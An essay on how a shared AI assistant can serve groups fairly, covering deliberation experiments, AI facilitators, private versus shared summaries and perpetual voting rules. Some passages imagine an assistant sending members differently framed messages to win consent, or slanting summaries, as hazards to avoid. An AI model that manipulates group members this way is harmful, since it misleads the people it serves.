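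*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well the reward model predicts each member's ranking. If it predicts less well for somebody who writes in non-standard English, that person in effect casts a less accurate vote. The paper suggests letting members see and correct the predictions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine narrows down the candidates using inferred preferences and people rank only the four finalists, so a statement that Cleo would have loved may be eliminated before she sees it.

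### Agreeing on words

Critics doubt that endorsing a statement amounts to finding common ground. According to *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), rankings can't show whether participants engaged with one another's views or whether the model just found a framing that nobody minded. The paper calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two further objections. Volpe argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

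The first objection is the most serious for a shared assistant. Participants changed their positions as well as ranking texts, which answers part of it. But they never spoke to each other, so the experiment can't show that they understood why others disagreed. Ana and Ben might both endorse "We want the flat to be comfortable without wasting money" even if one wants 19 degrees and the other wants 22. A group that has to act needs the number, but a model that selects statements for approval may leave it out because including it could reduce approval.

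Tessler and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement. Describing a disagreement fairly is a useful aim, and perhaps a better one than consensus. Ana and Ben would at least know what they still have to settle if the statement gave both temperatures and the reasons for them.

### Facilitators in live discussions

A facilitator that joins the conversation instead tries to get the members to share what they know and consider it before they decide.

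Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* with 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member had some of the facts about each city. If each good point counts as 1 and each bad point as −1, Eldoron scored 6 on all the facts together and its closest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But the researchers divided the facts so that each member's share made Myloria look best. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile* task, because the group can find the best option only by pooling what its members know.

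Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, some had a human facilitator without professional training, and some had GPT-4o, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

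AI facilitation didn't improve the groups' decisions. Eldoron was chosen by 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator and 31% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI-facilitated groups had decided by adding up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups had the right information and still preferred the city they had liked at the start.

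Participants nevertheless rated the AI above the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information. They also found it more distracting, which isn't surprising given that its messages averaged 79 words and human messages averaged nine. It often called on quiet members by name. Some were glad of the prompt, while one felt "singled out" in front of the group.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, found a wider gap between what people liked and what the facilitator changed. In groups of three, 879 people discussed three times how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. In the larger of two studies, with 225 groups, one round had no facilitator, one had an AI that mainly summarised, and one had an AI that watched for problems such as agreeing too early.

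Neither AI significantly increased agreement, perhaps because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after discussion in the first round. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive. But members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages, 14 per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little harsh, because counting turns wouldn't detect whether someone who spoke as often as before had their point acknowledged for the first time.

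The facilitators also changed where some of the money went. Members gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting AI than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI often repeated a member's unusual split in its summary, which made the split look more like a serious starting point. Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so the size of the effect needs confirming. Still, a neutral-sounding recap can evidently favour one member's number over another's, and neither a satisfaction survey nor a consensus score would reveal this.

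Some of the annoyance is avoidable. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 53 rules for facilitators based on 432 facilitated conversations. Many of the rules were about when to stay silent. In 462 new conversations, a facilitator using these rules wrote 29% fewer words than one using prompts written by experts, and people reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60). Groups did about equally well at their tasks. The two sets of conversations took place at different times with different people, so something other than the rules could explain part of the change.

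### Private messages or group messages?

All these facilitators wrote to the whole group. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, compared that with writing to each member privately. They had in mind both people who now bring their own assistants to meetings and current shared assistants such as Claude Tag.

The experiment had 138 groups of three strangers, randomly assigned to three conditions with 46 groups in each. Every group had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Candidate A had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each, but each member saw only part of the information, so a different candidate looked best to each of them. The members talked by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately. They earned a bonus only if all three chose A.

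In the two AI conditions, a model checked the chat every ten seconds for new messages. It scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate when the group seemed to agree too fast. If the highest score was above 70, the system generated that message in a second step. In one condition the whole group saw the message, while in the other each member had a separate facilitator whose messages only that member could read. The AI had access to the candidates' ratings only if somebody mentioned them in the chat.

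| | No facilitator | Private messages | Group messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members chose A | 15 groups | 26 groups | 26 groups |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| No unanimous vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Privately held facts about A that members shared, on average | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 2.69, which appears for both AI conditions. The outcome is a unanimous vote for the right candidate, and each figure compares one AI condition with no facilitator. The odds of success were 26 to 20 with the AI and 15 to 31 without it:

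$$\frac{26/20}{15/31}\approx 2.69$$

The two odds ratios are identical because 26 groups happened to succeed in each AI condition. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high, but the success rate was only about 1.7 times as high, rising from 32.6% to 56.5%. The 95% confidence interval for each odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

Private and group messages may not work equally well, even though both produced the same figure. With only 46 groups per condition, the tie is compatible with a true gap of about 20 percentage points in either direction. Ruling out a gap of that size would require a much larger experiment.

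The second and third rows of the table are derived from the odds ratios for unanimity that Córdova and colleagues report. These correspond to 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private messages and 38 with group messages, of which 65%, 70% and 68% were right. This suggests that the AI groups succeeded more often largely because they agreed more often, and they also made a few more unanimous mistakes. A hiring panel that decides by majority might gain less, since some of the split groups may already have had two votes for A.

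Even so, the result is more encouraging than that of Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. The later facilitator used a newer model, GPT-5, and could challenge an early consensus. The task was also easier in one respect, because the members began with three different favourites, which gave them something to argue about, while all five members in the earlier task began with the same wrong favourite.

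The conditions differed in the facilitators' instructions as well as in who could read the messages. The group facilitator's instructions listed which member held which kind of information, for instance that one knew about teaching and another about funding. Each private facilitator had this list only for its own member. The group facilitator could therefore ask the right person for a missing fact, which may be why members shared more facts. Its nudges also reached more people, since everyone saw a nudge meant for one. When the two conditions were compared directly, the difference in facts shared (2.3 against 1.9) wasn't statistically significant.

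People preferred the group facilitator. They rated it higher on all eight questions about its usefulness, significantly higher on seven, and the largest gap was in whether they felt they were collaborating with it. One person with a private facilitator complained that it "had different responses for every group member". Córdova and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hyo Jin Do and colleagues, in which private nudges worked better than public ones but participants found the private ones less transparent. An assistant could reasonably nudge a shy member in private and post its summaries to everybody, though the experiment didn't test that combination.

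Whichever way the messages went, the group still had to choose one candidate. Private messages divided the help and left the decision joint.

### What can be split

An assistant can often give each member a separate version of a summary, explanation or reminder, and Gârbacea's case for personalization applies to these too. Ana can have her two lines and Ben the reasoning he wants. Mia can have a simpler explanation of the new heating schedule, and a flatmate who uses a screen reader can have a version without a table. Ben's reminder to pay the rent can arrive the evening before it is due, and Ana's an hour before.

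These versions differ in how they present the facts or in which facts a particular reader needs. The temperature, the date and the amount of the rent are the same in every version. Separate versions cause problems when they give conflicting facts, or when the group needs the text to do more than inform each reader.

Members who get separate explanations still share one action, and the explanations may even hide that the decision favors some of them over others. If the heating schedule mostly suits Ana, a warm and attentive message to Ben could make him feel consulted even though the schedule wasn't changed to suit him. In Parisi and colleagues' study, participants felt more included without getting a larger share of the conversation, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

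### When everyone has to know that everyone knows

Sometimes people need to know what the others have read. Suppose five friends have booked restaurant Y, and the assistant moves the dinner to restaurant W by messaging each friend privately. Ana now knows about the change, but not whether the others do. If she thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to have received the same message, independently of the rest, she can be only about 66% sure that they all have. She may write to Cleo to check, and Cleo may then wonder whether the plan has changed again.

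One message in the group chat lets each friend see that it went to all of them. Game theorists call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Groups need something close to this whenever each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, as when they decide where to meet, when to stop editing a document, or who is in charge while Ana is on holiday. The assistant can still privately send each person directions from home, as long as the place and time also appear where everyone can see them.

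### When the versions disagree or give something away

Separate versions can contradict each other by accident. A model that writes five summaries could get a date wrong in any of them, and readers who see only their own summary won't notice the contradiction. Checking every version against every other takes 10 comparisons for five people and 190 for twenty. It is easier to write one common text first and check each version against that, which takes one comparison per person.

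Contradictions of emphasis are harder to catch. If the assistant tells Ben "Ben's proposal is still under discussion" and tells Ana "Nobody supported Ben's proposal", both statements can be true of the same meeting, yet Ben and Ana would expect opposite outcomes. A good test is to imagine the two readers comparing their messages. If either would feel misled, the assistant has changed the substance as well as the style.

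The same comparison can expose a secret. If CC, Google's family agent, sent separate morning briefs, Ana's might list the surprise party she was planning for Ben on Saturday evening, while Ben's left it out. If Ben glanced at her phone and saw an entry that his own brief lacked, he would realize that somebody was hiding something from him on Saturday, which would mostly spoil the surprise.

An assistant can reduce this risk by always including a line in every member's brief saying that it may leave out other people's private items. Its presence on the day of the party then reveals nothing. The assistant mustn't lie to hide an omission, such as by telling Ben that nobody has plans for Saturday. The line also won't protect a secret from someone who sees both versions, and the assistant should assume that a housemate or colleague eventually will.

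### Two agreements under one name

Separate messages do the most damage when an assistant uses them to win consent. Suppose the assistant proposes heating the living room to 22 degrees in the evenings. It tells Ana that this is a one-month trial to find out the cost, and it tells Ben that his evenings will be warm from now on. Both agree. When Ana turns the heating down after a month, each believes the other has broken their word.

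This resembles the spurious unanimity over Mongin's bridge, except that the bridge's supporters had their own expectations, whereas here the assistant supplied them. An assistant that learns which framings people accept could start doing this without anyone intending it, because Ben will say yes more often to a message that mentions only what he likes.

The terms of a deal should therefore be in one text that everybody reads before agreeing. Similarly, a human mediator meets the parties separately but has them sign the same document. The assistant can still explain to Ben what the terms mean for his evenings, as long as it includes the part he won't like, which is that he and Ana will have to decide again after a month.

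Sending everyone the same text doesn't fully prevent misunderstanding. If it says only that the flat will be "warmer in the evenings for now", Ana and Ben can read their different hopes into it, much as critics fear people do with the Habermas Machine's statements. The assistant should ask about the points they might interpret differently, which here are how long the arrangement lasts and what happens afterwards.

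### A meeting summary for a manager and an employee

Suppose Ana manages Ben, and they meet to discuss a product launch. They move the launch from 3 to 10 March because two tests have failed. Ben agrees to send new test results by 24 February and asks for a second tester. Ana says she will answer by Friday. In separate private chats before the meeting, Ana told the assistant that she may give the next project to Cleo, and Ben told it that he is applying for other jobs. The assistant now writes a summary for each of them.

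| Part of the summary | Ana's version | Ben's version | May it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The launch moves from 3 to 10 March. | The same words | No |
| Tasks | Ben will send the test results by 24 February. Ana will tell the client about the new date. | The same words | No |
| Open question | Ben asked for a second tester. Ana will answer by Friday. | The same words | No |
| Reason for the delay | Two tests of the payment page failed. | Two tests of the payment page failed, both when the bank declined a card. | In detail only |
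| Personal reminder | Ask finance before Friday what a second tester would cost. | The test plan from the last launch is in your folder. | Yes |
| The next project and the job applications | Left out | Left out | No |

The first two rows need identical wording because Ana and Ben will each act on what the other has promised. Ana will give the client a date that depends on Ben's tests, and she needs to know that he has seen the deadline worded the same way.

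The assistant could mislead Ben and Ana by softening the open question differently for each of them, without saying anything false. Ben's version could say "Ana is considering a second tester", and Ana's could say "You made no commitment on a second tester". Ben might then accept 24 February because he expects help, while Ana expects him to manage alone. The heating trial had the same problem, but here a client is also waiting.

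The assistant can explain the delay to Ben and Ana in different detail because Ben has to fix the fault and Ana only has to explain it. Ana's shorter sentence leaves out a detail but gives the same cause. The difference would matter if the assistant told Ana the cause was "testing delays" and told Ben it was a fault in the payment page, because only one of those explanations makes Ben look slow.

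The reminders are safe to separate because each concerns the reader's own work. Ana's shows that she is looking into the cost, but Ben could probably have guessed that. A reminder that she had already decided to refuse would reveal more, so it doesn't belong in a document that she might forward to him without thinking.

The assistant leaves the private matters out of both versions, including the one for the person who confided them. People forward summaries, open them on shared screens and search them months later. Ana already knows her own plans for Cleo, so her meeting summary doesn't need to include them.

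Ana might also ask for a line in her copy about how Ben performed, such as "Ben seemed unprepared". The assistant should refuse, because Ben couldn't correct a judgement he can't see, and Ana could later use it in his appraisal as though it came from a neutral record. She can still write her own notes under her own name. A workable rule is that the summary should include a claim about Ben only where he can read it. This matters more between a manager and an employee than between friends, because the company chooses the assistant and its settings, and Ben may have no practical way to object.

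To produce these versions, the assistant could post the common part first and give Ana and Ben a day to correct it, as the Habermas Machine does with its critiques. It would then add the personal notes underneath, marked as personal, so that each knows the other has some too. If a correction changes the common part, the assistant should tell them both.

Suppose Ben replies that he accepted 24 February only on condition that he gets a second tester, but Ana remembers no condition. The assistant can write in the common part that Ana understood the date as firm and Ben as conditional. They then have until Friday to sort it out, instead of discovering the problem on 24 February. The assistant shouldn't give each of them the version they remember, or use wording vague enough to satisfy both.

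The assistant should save only the common part to its memory of the project. If Cleo joins in April and asks what Ben promised, she should get an answer that both Ana and Ben had the chance to correct.

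## Fairness when the same group decides again and again

Ana and Ben can each have their own notes on a meeting, but with one television they have to watch the same film. If they watch a film every week, they can share out the choices.

Suppose five friends watch a film together every week for ten weeks. Ana, Ben and Cleo always want a comedy, and Dan and Eva always want a thriller. A majority vote is a reasonable way to pick one film, but if the group uses it every week, they watch ten comedies and no thrillers, and Dan and Eva's votes never affect the choice.

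A proportional outcome would be six comedies and four thrillers. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) uses nearly the same example, with five friends who dine together every week, three of whom prefer French food and two Indian. Lackner measures each supporter's influence on a choice as 1 divided by the number of people who supported it. Six comedies give Ana, Ben and Cleo an influence of 6/3 = 2 each, and four thrillers give Dan and Eva 4/2 = 2 each. Five comedies and five thrillers would be less fair by this measure, because Ana would have 1.67 and Dan 2.5.

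Proportionality reduces the total number of times people get what they want. Ten comedies would give 30 occasions on which somebody watched the kind of film they wanted, while the six-four split gives only 26.

### A vote that shrinks with each win

The group can get this result without planning the ten weeks in advance. Each person's vote has the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+\text{past wins}}$$

where a win is any week in which the group watched something that person had voted for. The film with the highest total weight wins. Here are the first six weeks, with ties going to comedies.

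| Week | Ana, Ben and Cleo | Dan and Eva | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Comedy |
| 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Thriller |
| 3 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Comedy |
| 4 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Comedy (tie) |
| 5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | Thriller |
| 6 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | Comedy |

The next four films are a thriller, a comedy, a comedy (after another tie) and a thriller, for a total of six comedies and four thrillers. If ties went to thrillers, the films in weeks 4 and 5 would swap, as would those in weeks 9 and 10, but the totals would be the same. In Critch's formula, people gain weight by predicting events correctly, but here a person's weight grows only relative to other people's, when those other people win.

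Lackner calls a method of this kind a *perpetual voting rule*. It uses the current votes and the record of past decisions to pick each winner, but no information about future decisions. People may vote for as many options as they like, and the options can change from week to week, so the rule still works when people's tastes don't divide neatly into comedies and thrillers.

### Three tests for a rule

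Lackner judges these rules by three properties:

- *Simple proportionality*: if everyone always wants the same single option, each option wins in proportion to its number of supporters.
- *Independence of unanimous decisions*: a choice that everybody agrees on doesn't affect later choices.
- *Bounded dry spells*: there is a limit, depending only on the size of the group, to how many times in a row anyone can lose.

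| Rule | Comedies–thrillers | Proportional | Ignores unanimous choices | Limits losing streaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority every week | 10–0 | No | Yes | No |
| 1/(1 + past wins) | 6–4 | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Reset | 5–5 | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Quota | 6–4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Consensus | 6–4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule used above passes only the first test. Suppose all five friends agree on the film for nine weeks before their tastes divide. Everyone then has nine wins, so one more win barely changes anybody's weight, and the comedy fans get the next five films before Dan and Eva reach a tie. Whoever sets the agenda could cause this by adding choices that everyone agrees on.

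Losing streaks can be much longer. If Eva agrees with the other four for 52 weeks and then wants only westerns, she will lose every vote for the next 159 weeks, or just over three years. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, proved that any rule whose weights depend only on the number of wins, or only on the number of losses, allows streaks of unlimited length. They also proved that such rules can have at most one of the three properties.

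Perpetual Reset limits losing streaks by adding 1 to a person's weight after every loss and returning it to 1 after a win. In a group of five, everybody wins at least once in any eight decisions. But in the film example the two sides alternate, which gives Dan and Eva more than their share.

Perpetual Consensus has all three properties. After each decision, the winners lose as many points in total as there are people in the group, split equally among them, and then everyone receives one point. Ana, Ben and Cleo each lose 5/3 of a point when a comedy wins, while Dan and Eva each lose 5/2 when a thriller wins. When all five agree, each loses one point and gets one back, so their weights stay the same. The drawback is that a person's weight can fall below zero. Their vote then doesn't count until their weight recovers, which could be awkward to explain to them.

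No rule can guarantee everybody a proportional share every time. If eight people face three yes-or-no decisions, and each person wants a different one of the eight possible combinations, somebody will lose all three whatever the group decides. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) examines how far a rule can limit such disappointments.

Lackner therefore also compared the rules in 10,000 simulated series of 20 decisions, each with a group of 14 voters and a group of six. Perpetual Quota, which is designed to keep each person's wins close to their fair share, did best overall. The 1/(1 + past wins) rule spread influence less evenly than its result in the film example suggested. Letting randomly ordered voters narrow down the options also did badly, because the luck of the order evens out only over a long series.

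### Taking turns

The friends could instead take turns choosing. With two turns each, they would again watch six comedies and four thrillers, and they would only need to remember whose turn was next.

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) analyses what this and other methods can guarantee when a group faces several decisions at once. It defines a person's *proportional share* as the total utility they would get by deciding everything alone, divided by the number of people. Dan's share is ten films divided by five people, or two films. No method can guarantee everyone this share in every case, because a group with only one decision may have to disappoint someone completely. Taking turns guarantees it *up to one issue*, meaning that each person would reach their share if the group changed at most one decision in that person's favour. Weekly majority voting fails this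 test, because one extra thriller would still leave Dan a film short.

Taking turns can miss good compromises. Suppose Ana and Ben are planning two evenings, and for each one they can choose Ana's favourite activity, Ben's favourite, or a compromise. A favourite is worth 1 to the person who prefers it and 0 to the other, while the compromise is worth 2/3 to both. Taking turns gives each of them a total of 1, but compromising on both evenings gives each of them 4/3.

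They could find the compromise by applying the product rule from the dinner example to their total utilities. For the ten films, this rule also picks six comedies and four thrillers, because 6³ × 4² is 3,456, while seven and three gives 3,087 and five each gives 3,125. Conitzer and colleagues proved that the rule always gives a Pareto-optimal plan in which everyone gets their proportional share up to one issue.

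The product rule has a weaker guarantee on another measure, the *round robin share*. This is what a person would get from taking turns if they picked last and got nothing from anyone else's picks. Taking turns always provides at least this share, but with *n* people the product rule guarantees only 1/*n* of it. Choosing the plan with the highest minimum utility (then the highest second-lowest, and so on) guarantees the full round robin share once the scores are suitably scaled, but only half of the proportional share up to one issue.

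The two rules that search for the best overall plan also require knowing all the decisions in advance, and can take impractically long to compute when there are many. An assistant can avoid both problems by choosing the option each week that maximises the product of everyone's wins so far. In the film example, this again gives six and four.

### Saving votes for what matters

None of these rules for counting wins distinguishes a film that Dan mildly prefers from one he has waited all year to see. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposes a way to make that distinction for committees that vote on a series of yes-or-no questions. Every member gets one vote per meeting and can use it or save it, so someone who saves their votes from two meetings has three at the next.

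In Casella's simplest example, two people meet twice. The strength of each person's preference is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and neither knows how strongly they will feel at the second meeting. Each does best by voting at the first meeting only if their preference is stronger than the average of 0.5. This raises each person's expected benefit over the two meetings from 0.25 under ordinary voting to about 0.28. Any other cut-off between 0 and 1 also does better than ordinary voting, as long as both people use the same one.

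With more people, storing votes can make the group worse off. Casella's analysis suggests that it should still help if the group is large enough, its preferences aren't too polarised or the series is long enough. In the laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), participants cast more votes when they cared more. They didn't follow the theoretically best strategy, but the group did almost as well as if they had.

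Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, found that a minority can win occasionally by saving its votes for the issues it cares about most. How often Dan and Eva win depends on how the others vote. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each spend one vote a week, Dan and Eva can save theirs and win every second film by four votes to three. If the majority learns to save votes too, Dan and Eva may win fewer films. Lackner objects to storable votes because a minority has to play well to get its share. An assistant could advise Dan on when to spend his votes, but if it also advised Ana, it would be helping both sides outguess each other.

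### Guarantees for people who agree

A proportional share for each person alone is fairly small. Dan's share was only two films, and he got four because Eva shared his taste. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) therefore studied guarantees for groups in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. If 40% of the members share an acceptable option in every round, about 40% of the decisions should go their way. If they agree in only half the rounds, they are due about 20%. The guarantee covers any set of people who happen to agree, so they don't have to register as a group.

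How strong the guarantee can be depends on how much the assistant knows about the future. Chandak and colleagues examined three rules:

| Rule | What it needs to know in advance | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Each decision puts a load of 1 on its supporters, and the rule keeps the heaviest load as low as possible |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | Everyone gets an equal budget, and supporters pay for each decision |
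| Proportional Approval Voting | Every vote in every round | The rule picks the series with the highest total score, where a person's first win counts 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on |

Sequential Phragmén is the natural choice for friends who don't know how many more films they will watch. It picks the same first six films as in the table above, because a comedy puts a load of 1/3 on each of three people and a thriller puts 1/2 on each of two. Its guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a decision counts as satisfying a group if at least one member likes it, and that can be a different member each time. In one example from Chandak and colleagues, six of ten people agree on an option in all ten rounds, yet each of them likes only five of the decisions.

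The Method of Equal Shares ensures that at least one of those six people likes six decisions, but this guarantee covers only groups that agree in every round. Proportional Approval Voting also protects groups that agree some of the time. An assistant could use it to plan a two-week holiday, where the friends can vote on every day's outing before they leave.

The team tested the rules on simulated groups and on ballots from US elections in 2020 and 2022. In several of the simulations, choosing the most popular option every time left the least satisfied quarter of voters with almost nothing, and taking turns gave the lowest average satisfaction. On the real ballots, Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than the usual method and barely lowered the average. This suggests that fairness over time can require little loss in average satisfaction when people disagree about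 different things. The loss is larger in the film example because the same three people oppose the same two every week.

An assistant could also predict people's votes instead of asking for them. Chandak and colleagues trained a model for each country on its people's answers about whom a self-driving car should spare, then used the model's predictions as that country's votes. When the countries' preferences weren't very similar, combining the votes with proportional rules gave much fairer results than training one model on everybody's answers. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes systems that merge everyone's preferences once into a single scoring formula from systems that combine them afresh for each decision. Merging once is simpler, but combining afresh lets the assistant take account of who lost last time.

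### How people choose for a group

People who choose for others don't usually calculate products or loads. Masthoff, in *Group modeling*, gave 39 students the ratings that three imaginary viewers had given to ten video clips. The students chose which clips the three should watch if they had time for one clip, two clips, and so on up to seven. One clip had ratings of 10, 10 and 1, so choosing it would delight two viewers and make the third miserable.

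The students used several recognisable strategies, such as choosing the clips with the highest average rating, the highest minimum rating, or the highest average among clips that nobody hated. They cared about fairness and avoiding misery for individuals. However, most built each longer list by adding to the previous one, which may have discouraged strategies that balance a whole series.

In a second experiment, people judged how satisfied they would be with whole sequences. They cared more than Masthoff had expected about every viewer getting to see their favourite clip, even if it made someone else miserable. The first and last clips also mattered more than the rest. In a third experiment, a clip's effect on mood, and its topic, changed how people rated the next one. Counting wins leaves out all these effects. For example, Dan's four thrillers may please him less if he finds them mediocre,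 or if the season ends with a comedy he hates.

*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey, describes a finer measure used in recommender systems. It scores each person's satisfaction by comparing how good the group's list is for them with how good a list made for them alone would be. The method averages these scores over the rounds, then tries to raise the group's satisfaction while reducing the gap between its most and least satisfied members. In the film example, the gap is 1 with ten comedies, 0.2 with six and zero with five, so this method would tend to favour five films each, whereas proportional rules favour six and four. I prefer the even split for five close friends and the proportional one for a club of fifty, where an even split could give half the programme to a single member with unusual tastes.

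*FAIRO* (2023) describes a research system that counts how often it has satisfied each person and uses those counts when it adapts a shared environment. It improved fairness by an average of 36% over the approaches it was compared with, and in one application average satisfaction was about 0.64 out of 1 in every room. But the satisfaction figures were measured after the system settled, which took about 12,000 samples. If each sample is one decision, a heating system that makes a decision every five minutes would need six weeks to settle. Friends choosing one film a week would need about 230 years, so a simple rule that is fair from the second week suits them better.

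### Who moves their appointments?

Scheduling is a harder test because each new meeting may require someone to move another appointment. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five people a separate AI agent and a private calendar with 16 slots. Five meetings arrived one after another, each involving three of them. The agents could message each other to agree on a time, and moving an existing appointment carried a penalty.

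CalBench measures how the agents share this burden. For each agent, it takes the cost that agent bore and subtracts the cost it would have borne in the lowest-cost schedule possible. The agent's score is how far this excess is from the average excess of the five agents, so lower scores are fairer. If one agent has an excess of 3 and the others have none, the average is 0.6, so the first agent scores 2.4 and the others score 0.6 each.

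When every appointment cost the same to move, the seven models scored between 0.40 and 0.62. When costs varied, scores ranged from 0.63 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 Mini protected privacy well, but its agents mentioned their own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues audited, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Other agents couldn't take those costs into account if they didn't know about them. A conventional program that sent every cost to the meeting's organiser scheduled all the meetings and scored 0.67, better than most of the language models.

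This measure can miss an uneven split of the work. Suppose Ana's appointments always have the lowest cost to move, so the lowest-cost schedule requires her to move all of them. If the agents follow it exactly, nobody has any excess and CalBench gives a perfect score, although Ana has done all the rearranging. Each game also ends after five meetings, and no credit carries over to the next. CalBench therefore usefully tests whether agents share *avoidable* costs evenly, but not whether the same colleague gives way every month. It also assumes that everyone reports their costs truthfully.

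### When the stakes differ

A count of wins gives a holiday the same weight as a Tuesday film, so Dan could win ten films and then be expected to accept a holiday he dreads. The easiest remedy is to keep separate counts for different kinds of decision, so that wins on films affect only films. Within one kind, Lackner suggests deciding in favour of people for whom an issue is critical and giving more weight later to those who yielded. Eva could then choose the film on her birthday, and the others would get more weight the following week. This also rewards exaggeration unless people have to give something up to claim that an issue is critical, as they do with storable votes.

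Some needs shouldn't count against a person in later decisions. If Cleo is allergic to shellfish, the assistant should rule out the seafood restaurant without counting that as a win for her. Other decisions can't be settled by taking turns. A company that announces 3 March one week and 10 March the next will only confuse its client.

### Members who join, leave or miss a week

Suppose Finn joins the film group after ten weeks. Under the 1/(1 + past wins) rule, he has a weight of 1. Ana, Ben and Cleo each have 1/7, and Dan and Eva each have 1/5, for a total of about 0.83. Finn could outvote all five combined in his first week.

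The assistant could start him with the group's average of 5.2 wins, which would give him a weight of about 0.16 and roughly the same say as everyone else. This works for the 1/(1 + past wins) rule, but Lackner notes that each rule needs its own answer, and that more than one answer may be reasonable.

People who leave early have the opposite problem, because they may never use the credit they have built up. Masthoff suggests giving these people, such as a child who has to go to bed halfway through the evening, more weight while they are there. A lodger who is moving out in a month could likewise get some priority in the last few choices before leaving.

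Absences are harder to handle. Counting a missed week as a loss lets Dan gain influence by staying at home, but ignoring it means that someone who works every other weekend falls behind through no fault of their own. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes software delegates that vote for absent members. A shared assistant could do this if it knew people's tastes, but a wrong guess would count as a win for Dan an outcome he neither wanted nor saw. Letting him correct the guess afterwards would mostly solve this.

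### Pretending to lose

If losing earns credit, people have a reason to pretend to lose. Suppose that in the first week all five friends want to see the same new film, but Dan and Eva claim they don't. The film wins anyway, and Dan and Eva enjoy it, but the assistant records a loss for each of them. Over the next nine weeks, they get four thrillers instead of the three they would have got if they had been honest.

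Lackner, Maly and Nardi proved in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) that this trick can succeed under every rule in two broad families, including the 1/(1 + past wins) rule. The only exception is choosing the option with the most votes each time, which gives no credit for past losses.

The trick can also backfire. The extra weight may change which option wins next, and a series of such changes can leave the person worse off overall. Working out whether a lie will help is computationally hard and requires knowing everyone's preferences on all later decisions. In simulations, Lackner and colleagues found that lying helped more often than it hurt, but that the risk was significant. Lying is unusually safe for Dan and Eva in the film example because everybody's tastes are fixed and known, which is often true of friends.

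An assistant can reduce the incentive to pretend by using a rule such as Perpetual Quota. Under this rule, winning with a broadly supported option only slightly reduces a person's influence on later decisions, so they gain less by denying that they like it. Friends will also notice if Dan laughs all the way through a film he voted against, which is a check that no voting rule provides.

### The record of past wins

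Any rule that makes up for earlier losses needs a record of them, so the assistant needs some memory. OpenAI switched memory off in ChatGPT's group chats. But the record can be tiny. The 1/(1 + past wins) rule needs only one number per person, which is much less intrusive than a profile of everyone's tastes.

But Dan can't check the assistant's counting from five numbers alone. Members need to see a list of past decisions, with the date, the options, who supported what and each person's count afterwards. They should be able to dispute an entry, and the account holder shouldn't be able to alter or erase one without the others seeing. Ordinary software should do the counting, because the memory systems tested in workplace discussions often lost track of who had said what.

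An open record also makes strategy easier, since Dan can see when he is one loss away from winning. I think this is worth accepting in a small group. Without the record, Ana could suspect favouritism every time a thriller won, and nobody could show her that she was wrong. Lackner and Maly point out that simple rules help people understand why an option won. "Dan and Eva have won once and the rest of you three times" is an explanation that five friends can check for themselves. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) adds that explanations can help members understand each other's constraints and adjust their requests.

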